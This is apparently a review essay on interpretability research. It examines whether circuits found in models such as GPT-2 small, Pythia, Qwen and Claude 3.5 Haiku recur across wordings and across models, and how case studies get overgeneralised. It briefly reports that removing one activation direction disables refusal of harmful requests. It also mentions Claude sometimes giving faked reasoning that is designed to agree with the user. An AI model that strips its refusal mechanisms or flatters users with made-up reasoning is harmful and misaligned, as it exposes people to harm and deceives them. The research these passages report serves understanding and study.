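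Both sentences use the same Name Mover Head to copy the answer, but comparing only the heads leaves out how that head identifies the answer, which is most of the task's difficulty. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, so the two circuits may differ or converge in ways it misses.

Translation changes the wording more drastically. Earlier research had found that models can use the same components for an IOI sentence and its translation, and Franco and colleagues confirmed this in mGPT, a multilingual model, with sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The signals between components varied more across languages. Circuits clustered first by sentence structure and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. The average distance between two languages' circuits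 also rose with the distance between the languages, with correlations of 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry. Four languages make only six pairs, so these correlations are weak evidence of a general pattern. There is stronger evidence that mGPT reuses components across languages while part of what those components communicate is specific to each language.

### Prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong

Franco and colleagues reasonably traced only correct answers, since a circuit for naming the indirect object should come from cases where the model names it. Their clusters therefore describe only GPT-2 small's successes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for what distinguishes the failures. They generated 300 IOI sentences from four templates and eight objects, had GPT-2 small continue each one, and counted an answer as correct if the first word was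 the right name. The model got 79.7% right.

Most of the errors came from sentences whose object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences (93.3%), compared with 19 of the 255 sentences that used the other seven objects (7.5%). Across five random sets of sentences, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93.3%. Someone writing IOI prompts would normally treat the object as interchangeable.

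The researchers then compared the activity of 24,576 sparse autoencoder features on failed and successful sentences. The feature that differed most had a label about cryptographic keys. To test whether the model was failing because it confused house keys with encryption keys, they removed the feature's contribution. The number of correct answers on the 45 "keys" sentences fell from three to two instead of rising. On the other four sets of sentences, a different feature differed most. The cryptographic-keys feature had detected the word "keys" without causing the failures, or at least without causing them alone.

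A simpler explanation is that "to" is often followed by "the" in sentences about giving keys, so the model may have continued with "the" rather than a name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report what it wrote, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the IOI circuit could be working normally on these sentences. A preference for "Mary" over "John" would still count as a success by logit difference, even if the model wrote "the".

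### From 13% to 99%

Three papers from 2026 give very different figures for GPT-2 small's accuracy at IOI. The table lists them along with the original result from Wang and colleagues.

| Source | Prompts | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000, from 15 templates | Right name scores above the wrong one | 99.3% |
| Rai and colleagues | 500 for each name order | Described as raw accuracy | 98.8% and 99.6% |
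| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300, from four templates | First word written is the right name | 79.7% |
| Xu | 500, from one template in both name orders | Right name is the top choice | 13% |
| Xu | The same 500 | Right name scores above the wrong one | 57% |

The figures near 99% probably measure the same thing. Rai and colleagues also report that GPT-2 small's accuracy at entity binding was 50% with two boxes, 37% with three and 23% with five. Guessing among the listed objects would give similar rates, which suggests that the researchers scored answers by comparing the candidates in the prompt.

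The 79.7% is lower because the test was stricter and because one of the objects was "the keys". Without that object, it would be 92.5%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say their figure is within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 99.3% in "Interpretability in the Wild" comes from the easier comparison between two names.

The lowest figures, from a comparison of four models in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), are harder to explain. The paper concludes that GPT-2 small does not solve the task. Scoring by the top choice can make a model look worse. OLMoE, a larger model in the same comparison, had the right name as its top choice on only 58.6% of the prompts but preferred it to the wrong name on 99.6%, because words other than names often ranked above both. But Moghadasi and Ghaderi also required the model to produce the right name, and got 79.7%.

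The 13% also fits badly with Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%. If the right name were the top choice on only 13% of their sentences, it would need to average at least 41% on the rest while always ranking below some other word. That is possible but very unlikely.

Scoring can't explain the 57%, because Xu made the same comparison between two names that Wang and colleagues did. The sentences don't look different enough to explain it either, since Xu's template closely follows the standard example. One possible cause is that GPT-2 splits some of the names into several tokens, which could distort both scores. Xu chose words that are single tokens for the three larger models, but they may not be for GPT-2. The cause remains unknown, and the result isn't a good reason to doubt the IOI circuit until someone reproduces it on the original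 sentences.

### Twelve prompts, no shared feature

Attribution graphs raise the same problem at a finer level. Ameisen and colleagues' twelve "during" prompts had no feature common to all twelve, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same output each time, a much narrower similarity than sharing a task.

That result could mean that Haiku reaches the same word by different routes in different contexts, or that the transcoder has split a single signal in the model into several narrow features. The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the result, since larger transcoders have narrower features. If so, two graphs could share no features even though the model did the same thing on both prompts.

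The unit of comparison affects how much two prompts seem to have in common. In mGPT, the components look shared across languages, but the signals look partly separate. With transcoder features, the division can be finer still. None of these levels is obviously right, so a claim that a mechanism recurs needs to specify the level at which it recurs.

### One mechanism with variations

One could accept all these results and still deny that GPT-2 small has several mechanisms for IOI. A single mechanism's activity will vary with its input, and some of its parts will matter more on some prompts than on others. A person has to carry a digit to add 36 and 59 but not to add 31 and 52, yet we wouldn't usually say that they know two ways of adding. On this view, we should expect one mechanism with variations to produce partly overlapping circuits.

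Some of the evidence fits this view well. In Qwen's circuits for entity binding, the overlap score falls steadily as the boxes get farther apart, from 0.60–0.76 for neighboring boxes to 0.41 for the first and eighth. Transfer also weakens gradually. Separate mechanisms would more naturally produce a sharp break between groups of positions. Rai and colleagues treat only pairs that transfer in neither direction as strong evidence of distinct mechanisms, and acknowledge that one-way transfer could mean one mechanism contains the other.

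The two name orders in GPT-2 small are a harder case. Franco and colleagues found that the signals reaching head 9.9 in the two circuits have a negative cosine similarity, meaning they point in partly opposite directions. Unrelated signals would usually have a similarity close to zero. The negative value could arise if both circuits use the same signal for a name's position, with opposite values for first and second.

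An older experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this interpretation. They replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' position signal with the signal from sentences with the names in the opposite order, and GPT-2 small reversed its preference from "Mary" to "John". The later heads seem to read the same position signal in both orders. If the two orders used unrelated signals, the later heads should have been less able to use the replacement, and the preference for "Mary" should have faded toward zero instead of reversing.

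A reversed signal explains only part of the difference between the two clusters, which also contain different components and directions. The Mary-first circuit fails on John-first prompts even when it works well on its own. GPT-2 small most likely uses the same final stage to copy the right name in both cases, while its earlier stages depend on the order of the names. If so, claims about the Name Mover Heads should hold for more wordings than claims about how those heads find the name to copy.

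## The same behavior in other models

A circuit that worked on every wording in GPT-2 small could still be specific to that model. Other models could give the same answers through a different mechanism, so researchers have to repeat the interventions on them to check.

### Six models, two or three heads

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the most controlled comparison in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. All six models rank the right name above the wrong one on 98.9 to 99.8% of prompts.

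Each test uses two prompts that differ only in which name appears twice. The base prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The donor prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so the right answer is "John". The researchers ran a model on the base prompt but replaced the outputs of a few attention heads at the final "to" with those heads' outputs on the donor prompt. The swap succeeds if the model now gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary", which means those heads carry enough information to determine the answer.

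Let μ(S) be the share of prompt pairs on which swapping the set of heads S succeeds. For a threshold τ, the measure is the size of the smallest set that exceeds it:

M(τ) = min { |S| : μ(S) > τ }

In each model, the researchers took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tested each of the 144 heads individually and every pair of them, in case a smaller set lay outside the 14.

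| Model | Best single head | Best two heads | Best three heads | Heads needed at τ = 90% | Heads needed at τ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

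At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the Stanford models needs two. The result is the same at any threshold from 48% to 90%. In each Stanford model, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passes.

However, the seed alone doesn't explain the gap between GPT-2 small and the other five models. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on different data with a different recipe, and the Stanford models also scale their attention scores differently from layer to layer. Comparing the five Stanford models with each other is a better test of the seed's effect, and at 90% they all need the same number of heads.

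The head counts do differ at the 95% threshold, but a difference of one head can also arise within a single training run. He and colleagues followed the model with seed 21 through the second half of its training. Its best pair of heads succeeded on 95.8% of prompt pairs at step 200,000, on 93.7 to 94.4% at the next three checkpoints, and on 96.3% at the end. The number of heads needed to reach 95% so went from two to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy stayed around 99%. The success rates are more informative than the counts, because a count can change when a rate moves by a fraction of a point. GPT-2 small's success rate of 90.5% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so on another sample of prompts the model might well need four heads to reach 90%.

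The count covers only part of the IOI circuit. GPT-2 small's three heads are all S-Inhibition Heads, which direct the attention of the Name Mover Heads. Swapping them changes that signal, so the Name Movers copy the other name without being swapped themselves. The test also swaps only heads at the final token, so it can't identify the heads that detect the repetition at the second "John", and it lets the MLP blocks run as usual. A count of three is therefore compatible with a circuit of 26 heads, and a count of two in another model doesn't mean that its whole circuit is smaller.

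The positions of the heads suggest that the Stanford models have much in common. Each sufficient pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, counting from layer 0. In GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition Heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the Name Movers are in layers 9 and 10. Each pair might therefore combine an S-Inhibition Head with a Name Mover, although the swaps alone can't establish that.

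### Matching heads between training runs

Head 8.6 in one model has no special relationship to head 8.6 in another, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. To compare individual heads, researchers have to find each head's closest counterpart. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this by comparing attention patterns. They trained small models in 26 configurations, with 50 runs for each configuration of two, four or eight layers and five runs for each of 12 layers. If Aᵢ(p) is the attention pattern of head i on prompt p, then

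similarity(i, j) = average over prompts of cos(Aᵢ(p), Aⱼ(p))

stability(i) = average over the other runs of the highest similarity(i, j) in the same layer

In a model with eight layers, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again toward the output. The dip was larger in deeper models and on longer prompts. The residual stream varied much less between runs than the heads did. Models trained with AdamW, an optimizer that steadily shrinks the weights, had considerably more stable heads than those trained with ordinary Adam.

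These scores partly depend on how distinctive a head is. If all eight heads in a layer attend mostly to the first token, each will have a near-perfect match in every other run, even if each copies something different. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbors, while those in the middle layers are the most distinctive. The high scores in the early and late layers are therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they seem. The low scores in the middle layers are more of a concern for circuit research, because a circuit usually depends on heads that do something unusual.

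### Algorithm, components and wiring

Two models can "have the same circuit" in different senses. They may use the same algorithm, such as finding the name that occurs twice and answering with the other one. They may have the same kinds of components, such as heads that copy whichever name they attend to. Or components with the same roles may also connect in the same way and have the same effect on one another.

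Two models can run the same algorithm with different components. For example, one might detect the repeated name with attention heads and another partly with MLP blocks. Models with the same components can also connect them differently. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia, a family of open models. Copy suppression heads lower the score of a name that the model already predicts. In GPT-2 small, where they are called Negative Name Movers, they make the answer worse by lowering the score of the right name, but in Pythia's IOI circuit they improve it by lowering the score of the wrong one. In Pythia, both names are already likely when the signal reaches these heads, and the heads suppress the name that has appeared more often.

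Tigges and colleagues make the best case that circuits are similar across models. They searched for circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. Induction heads appeared after about two billion tokens in most of the models, and Name Mover Heads after two to eight billion. Later in training, some heads gradually lost their function, but other heads took over their roles and performance didn't fall. The researchers conclude that the algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) usually stays the same despite these changes and is similar across model sizes.

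The researchers scored attention heads against types described in earlier papers, so their method could identify only known types. Each circuit had to reproduce only 80% of the model's performance. Circuits also grew with model size, so the larger ones could include additional mechanisms. All the models belong to one family, so the results are much better evidence about scale than about differences in training data or architecture.

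Some components also recur across tasks. Induction heads contribute both to IOI and to completing a date range with a later year. Similarly, Xu reports that Gould and colleagues found successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "11" into "12", in GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and several other models. Lieberum and colleagues looked for familiar mechanisms in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Venkatesh (2026) writes in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the standard techniques worked there, but the researchers only partly understood the components they found.

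Some mechanisms seem to recur at a coarser level than individual heads. He et al. tested whether refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream, as earlier work had reported. In five instruction-tuned models, removing one direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%, and adding one made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. They had to find the directions separately for each model. The models share a dependence on one direction, but the experiment doesn't show that the same components produce or read it in each model.

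### Three models with a billion active parameters

If the same kinds of component recur across models, removing one kind should do similar damage in each model. Xu tested this on IOI in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion for any token, because each token passes through eight of 64 "experts". Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured how often the model still ranked the right name first.

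| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% correct | 87.8% correct | 58.6% correct |
| Previous-token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name Mover Heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-Inhibition Heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most damaging removal differs between models. Removing random heads doesn't reproduce the main effects. OLMoE lost 18 points when its Name Movers were removed, but an average of 0.5 when equally many random heads were removed from the same layers. OLMo lost 32 points without its S-Inhibition Heads, compared with 6.6 for random heads. OLMo also lost 17 points without its Name Movers, but it is less certain that this loss is specific to those heads, because removing random heads lost it an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 8.8.

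Xu concludes that the three models implement the task differently, but the differences are smaller than they appear in the table. Removing the S-Inhibition Heads from OLMoE barely changed the number of correct answers but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The heads therefore contribute substantially to the preference for the right name in OLMoE too, but accuracy was too coarse a measure to detect it.

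Removing Pythia's Name Movers alone did no harm, but removing them together with the S-Inhibition Heads cut accuracy by 53 points and made the model score the wrong name higher on average. Xu suggests that earlier layers have already determined the answer and these heads only read it off. Backup heads could also explain the result. They take over when GPT-2 small's Name Movers are removed, so those heads would look unimportant by the same test.

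Pythia's previous-token heads are better evidence of a real difference between the models. Removing them nearly eliminated correct answers in Pythia but did no harm in the other two models. The removal also had no effect on Pythia's accuracy at completing date ranges, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the loss of correct answers.

Xu ran similar tests on date ranges, ordered sequences such as the days of the week, and matching people to cities. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same most important head type "at comparable effect size", which is a demanding definition of agreement. Previous-token heads were the most important type in five combinations, including three of OLMoE's four tasks, though the damage ranged from 6 to 82 points. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models tend to rely on these heads, but OLMoE is the only such model in the comparison.

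The sequence task also complicates earlier findings about successor heads. In OLMo and OLMoE, the strongest candidates attend mainly to the current item, as Gould and colleagues described. Pythia's strongest candidate gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one. But Xu selected candidates by where they attend, while Gould and colleagues defined successor heads by their output, so the search could have missed a successor head in Pythia.

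Each of Xu's three models comes from a single training run, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture, data and random seed. For GPT-2 small, He and colleagues report 99.6% accuracy on very similar sentences, which makes it more likely that Xu's figure of 57% came from a faulty test.

### How concentrated a circuit is

Venkatesh argues that the design of a model's attention layers matters more than its size. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to do 80% of the possible damage.

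| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeating a random sequence | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts that all models in the family know | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

The gap is large, but a removal in Qwen isn't equivalent to one in Pythia. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the 12 heads in each layer share two sets of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts six heads and is closer to six removals in Pythia. That could explain the whole difference on IOI, but not the difference between 1 and 50 on factual recall.

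A more serious problem is that the single removal that breaks IOI or factual recall in these two Qwen models is in layer 0, which handles basic processing of the input. Xu found that removing five random heads from OLMo's layer 0 lowered its accuracy on sequences by 57.5 points on average. Damage in this layer can therefore disrupt a task without being specific to it. Venkatesh's controls for these tasks removed heads from other layers, so they don't rule this out.

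In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, He and colleagues found that no single head at the final token could carry the answer to an IOI prompt 90% of the time. That took three to five heads. The results are compatible, because removing a part can break a task even if that part doesn't contain the answer.

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training recipes, and that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models. Venkatesh also claims that factual recall suddenly collapses to a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. That claim depends on the smallest Qwen model, for which Venkatesh reports eight removals in the text but one in the results table.

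He et al. found that, by their measure, the number of attention heads needed for factual recall does not steadily rise or fall with model size. Among Qwen2.5 models that were all at least 99.9% accurate at naming capitals, the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions each needed three heads to carry the answer, while the 1.5-billion version needed two. All three use grouped-query attention, so neither size nor attention design alone predicts the number.

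### Rhyme planning in open models

In one of the best-known results from attribution graphs, Anthropic changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhyme word at the line break, and the rest of the line changed as well. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights are private, but two groups have looked for the same behavior in open models.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for calling something planning. In forward planning, the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one. Finding a future word in the model's activity isn't enough to meet either condition, because the model might not use that information. Meeting only the first condition isn't enough for planning either. After "The capital of Texas",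 a model might already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the accountant sentence and others that call for "an", the two smallest models always chose "a". Larger models did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these cases right. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had similar features for the planned word. Multiplying those features by five on prompts the models had failed made them choose "an" much more often, which suggests that they had the right features but activated them too weakly.

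The results for poetry were less like Haiku's. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines and asked for a second line. The largest model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time. Its graphs suggest that it writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that represent the approaching end of a line cause it to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

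To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added those for a different one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, and had the model fill in the missing word while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the model had built the altered line to reach that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often there than in the original line. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both.

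This is evidence against strong backward planning, but it doesn't rule out a weak form. The steering was active in both conditions and may have overwhelmed any small advantage from the wording. The largest models also had a few features that promoted a specific rhyme word shortly before it appeared, such as one that promoted "night" before the model wrote "in the night". Steering with these features in ordinary stories sometimes led the models to write a fitting phrase, which suggests planning over a few words rather than a whole line.

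In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and called implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present from one billion parameters. Their method needs no transcoder. To steer a model toward a new rhyme, they averaged its activity at the end of lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the result at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

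To test for backward planning, the researchers took a second line the model had written, removed its last word and the whole first line so that nothing indicated a rhyme, and had the model complete the line again. If the model had chosen the earlier words to suit the rhyme, it should return to that rhyme more often than chance, and all the models did. But the poem's subject could have a similar effect. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about stars, after which "light" is a likely word whether or not the model planned it.

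Both studies found that information at the end of the first line influences the rhyme, so forward planning seems to recur in several families of models. They disagree about backward planning partly because they used different standards. Maar and colleagues looked for any effect above chance, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for an altered line that made the new rhyme easier to reach. Maar and colleagues also mainly steered toward a sound such as "-ight", whereas the features in Haiku represented particular words such as "rabbit". Evidence that a model prepares a sound in advance doesn't show that it has already chosen a word and is writing the line to fit. Both groups studied Qwen-3 models, so running both tests on the same couplets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests.

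## How readers move from a few cases to whole models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models before they called planning a universal mechanism. Earlier, on the day Anthropic published its case studies, Kahn (2025) reported in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* that the research resolved key questions about how Claude, "and probably most other LLMs, work". At that point the evidence came almost entirely from selected prompts in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

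Written out in full, the inference from a few cases to whole models looks like this:

1. The mechanisms in the published cases are real.
2. The researchers did not choose the cases for being clean, meaning that a short diagram can explain them.
3. The behaviors that nobody has examined resemble the published ones.
4. So the model generally works this way, or the same method will explain the rest of it given more resources.

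Hardly anyone argues this explicitly, but a reader who draws the conclusion from the cases needs all three premises or a substitute for them.

### Testing the premises

The evidence is best for the claim that the mechanisms are real. In the strongest cases, such as the swap of Texas for California, an intervention changed the output in the specific way the graph predicted. That success can make readers too confident in the rest of the argument, because it confirms the mechanism only for the Dallas prompt.

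The claim about selection is false, because Lindsey and colleagues describe their own cases as successes and as a biased sample. The conclusion could still be true, but without the statistical reason for believing it, a reader needs some other reason to think that unexamined behavior resembles the published cases.

One such reason comes from how language models learn. In a discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers gave an example that they had left out of the paper. Asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer", and it has to anticipate the next word to choose "An" over "A". Text is full of such choices, so training rewards looking at least one word ahead almost everywhere. This is a good reason to expect some planning in many contexts, but it doesn't establish how far ahead a model looks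 or what mechanism it uses. The reward also isn't always enough, since the two smallest Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested always chose "a".

Reuse is another reason to generalize from a few cases. A model uses the same weights for every task, and some parts recur, such as the addition features that also help Haiku predict the year of a journal citation. Lindsey and colleagues say the amount of generalization they find is a lower bound, because transcoders can split one mechanism into several features. Shared parts may therefore be more common than the graphs show.

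Shared parts don't guarantee that whole behaviors will be equally easy to explain. Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance of making sense of each step in a computation, and the steps are independent. The chance of understanding a two-step computation is 64%, but for ten steps it is only 11%. Even if a model used the same kinds of parts throughout, the researcher could then explain most of its short computations but few of its long ones. The published cases are short, so they may make the model look easier to explain than it is.

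The two versions of the conclusion also need separate support. A model could consist entirely of describable mechanisms that a particular method can't show, as happened with attention. Or a method could capture everything but produce a result nobody can read. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe the model's mechanisms.

The phrase "given more resources" implies that the failures came from a shortage of resources. Some did, as when the transcoder was too small to learn certain features. Others came from holding attention fixed, and Kamath and colleagues needed a different method to recover the missing steps. So far, the evidence that new methods will explain more is stronger than the evidence that scaling up the same method will.

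### What selection does to ten clean cases

A simple example can show how much selection weakens the evidence. Suppose researchers draw ten behaviors at random and all ten are clean. If 90% of the model's behaviors are clean, this has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If only 25% are clean, the probability is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Someone who had considered the two shares equally likely should now favor 90% by about 366,000 to 1.

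Suppose instead that the researchers keep trying behaviors until they have ten clean ones, and publish those. They will eventually find ten whichever share is right.

| True share of clean behaviors | Chance that ten random cases are all clean | Chance of reaching ten clean cases by searching | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 100% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 100% | 20 |
| 25% | 0.0001% | 100% | 40 |

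Under this procedure, ten published successes are no evidence for either share over the other, so our reader should stay at even odds. In the other situation, the same ten diagrams and experiments are overwhelming evidence. A reader can't tell which situation applies by studying the diagrams more closely.

The number of attempts carries the information that the successes have lost. If researchers report 10 successes in 40 randomly chosen prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of clean prompts runs from about 14% to 40%. This is enough to reject 90%, and even 50%, though it still leaves nearly a threefold range. Getting the margin down to five percentage points either way would take nearly 300 prompts. (These counts are invented. They match the quarter that Lindsey and colleagues estimate, but we don't know their real numbers.)

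The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and most researchers choose cases in a way that falls somewhere between random sampling and searching for successes. Suppose that a fifth of all prompts suit the method, which succeeds on 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Its true success rate across all prompts is 24%. Researchers who unknowingly take half their prompts from the suitable fifth will see a rate of about 45%. A larger sample chosen in the same way would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 45%.

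A random sample also needs a population to draw from, and nobody has a list of a model's behaviors. Researchers could sample from users' conversations, which would count common requests many times. Or they could write a list of distinct tasks, which would give translating a haiku into Latin as much weight as answering a factual question. Both approaches would be reasonable, but they could give very different shares of clean behaviors. So "most of the model's behaviors are clean" isn't well defined until someone says how to count behaviors.

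### How "in this example" disappears

The Dallas case shows how a finding's scope can change as people retell it. On the same day as the paper, Anthropic published a summary for the public, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), and the technology site VentureBeat covered the research in *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* to argue for more research. It appears again in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an essay from about May 2026.

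| Source | Wording | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | "in this example, the model performs genuine two-step reasoning internally" | One prompt; the same sentence mentions the shortcut |
| Anthropic | "combining independent facts to reach its answer rather than regurgitating a memorized response" | One prompt; no shortcut |
| VentureBeat | "Claude performs genuine multi-step reasoning" | The model in general; no shortcut |
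| Amodei | "there is a 'located within' circuit" | One prompt, but a name that fits any place; no shortcut |
| *Tracing Thought in Language Models* | "The reasoning chain ran Dallas → Texas → Austin, executed in the wires" | One prompt; no shortcut |

Most of these versions still discuss only the one prompt, so they keep some of the limit that "in this example" expressed. Leaving out the direct association is a worse error. The paper describes two-step reasoning *alongside* that association, while Anthropic's summary describes reasoning *rather than* a memorized response, which isn't accurate even for the Dallas prompt. The problem with Amodei's phrase is subtler. He describes a path from Dallas to Texas on one prompt as a "located within" circuit. That name suggests that Haiku also uses the circuit to place Lyon in France, which someone would have to test.

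Anthropic's summary broadened the poetry finding in a similar way. It qualifies two of its three main findings: Claude "sometimes" thinks in a space shared between languages, and "on occasion" it gives an argument designed to agree with the user. But it states without qualification that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", although the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Kahn was more careful than the company and limited the planning to "certain kinds of tasks".

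VentureBeat quotes Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, on planning: "This is probably happening all over the place." He added that he would have guessed this before the research, and that the poem is the most compelling evidence so far. The couplet made him more confident in a view he already held for other reasons; he wasn't generalizing from it alone. This is sound reasoning, but a reader who remembers only the quoted sentence will think the poem established the general claim.

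Lindsey and colleagues compared Haiku with one smaller model and found that Haiku shares a larger proportion of its features between languages, more than twice as large according to Anthropic. Anthropic summarized this as shared circuitry that "increases with model scale". In the *Time* article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Billy Perrigo also reported a tendency of models as they get larger. He added that models might refuse harmful requests more consistently across languages, and might serve speakers of less common languages without needing vast amounts of text in those languages. These prospects are reasonable to raise, but the trend behind them is based on a comparison of only two models.

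Readers also join cases together. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggested that faked reasoning is a special case of planning ahead. In the poem, Claude picks the last word and works out a line to reach it, and in the math problem it picks the answer and works out steps to reach that. Lindsey and colleagues draw the same parallel, under the heading of working backward from a goal. The idea may be right, but the two descriptions could match because people chose similar words for them. Showing that the mechanism is the same would require finding shared features or making one intervention that affects both.

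The press coverage by Kahn, VentureBeat and Perrigo does include the method's limits, near the end and after the findings. All three report that the method captures only part of the computation and that analyzing the results takes a lot of human work. Perrigo's earlier description of researchers seeing "in perfect HD" which features were active is hard to reconcile with a transcoder that had a normalized error of about 22%.

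Popular articles can also make the scope of the findings clear. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* opens by calling the tool's view "limited" and naming Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* credits the field with explaining how models do "certain simple tasks". It also reports the finding most important to a reader who has seen only one clean case, that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task.

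The 2026 essay contains both habits. Its author describes the bleach-and-ammonia prompt under the heading "Safety was a Circuit, Not a Behavior", which turns one refusal into a claim about safety training. Several pages later, the author warns that every finding is about Haiku on specific prompts, and that whether the circuits exist in other models is an empirical question. The full essay gives an accurate picture, but a reader who remembers only the headings will come away with the broader claim.

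Writers who retell the research select again from the published cases. The rhyming poem appears in the reports by Kahn, VentureBeat, Perrigo and The Decoder, and in Amodei's essay. Someone who has read all five has seen the same case study five times, and may well remember it as several pieces of evidence.

None of this measures how much a diagram or a neat story changes what people believe. We have only occasional anecdotes, such as a LessWrong reader who had noticed Google DeepMind's doubts about sparse autoencoders and wrote that Anthropic's paper "pushed me a fair amount in the yay direction". To test whether that reader was swayed too far, one could give similar readers the same results with and without a diagram, then ask them what share of the model's behavior they thought researchers could explain.

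### Published circuits as answer keys

Case studies also influence which methods researchers trust. To test a new way of finding circuits, researchers need examples where they already know the answer. For a trained language model, the nearest thing to a known answer is usually a published circuit.

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ partly in this way. They traced circuits for indirect object identification, date ranges and gendered pronouns, and compared them with reference circuits. They measured precision, the share of a traced circuit's parts that are also in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's parts that ACC++ found.

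Suppose the reference contains 26 heads and a new method finds 30, of which 20 are in the reference. Its precision is 67% and its recall is 77%. If the reference is incomplete and the model also uses five of the ten extra heads, the method's real precision is 83%, and the comparison has counted five correct heads as errors. A method that made the same omissions as the reference would score higher. This is a real possibility for indirect object identification, where the original circuit did badly on the hardest test of completeness.

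The test also uses a single reference circuit, which assumes that the task has only one, but Franco and colleagues went on to find that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for the two name orders. High overlap with the reference is good evidence that ACC++ isn't finding random heads, but it can't show whether the method is right about the differences between prompts, which are its most interesting results.

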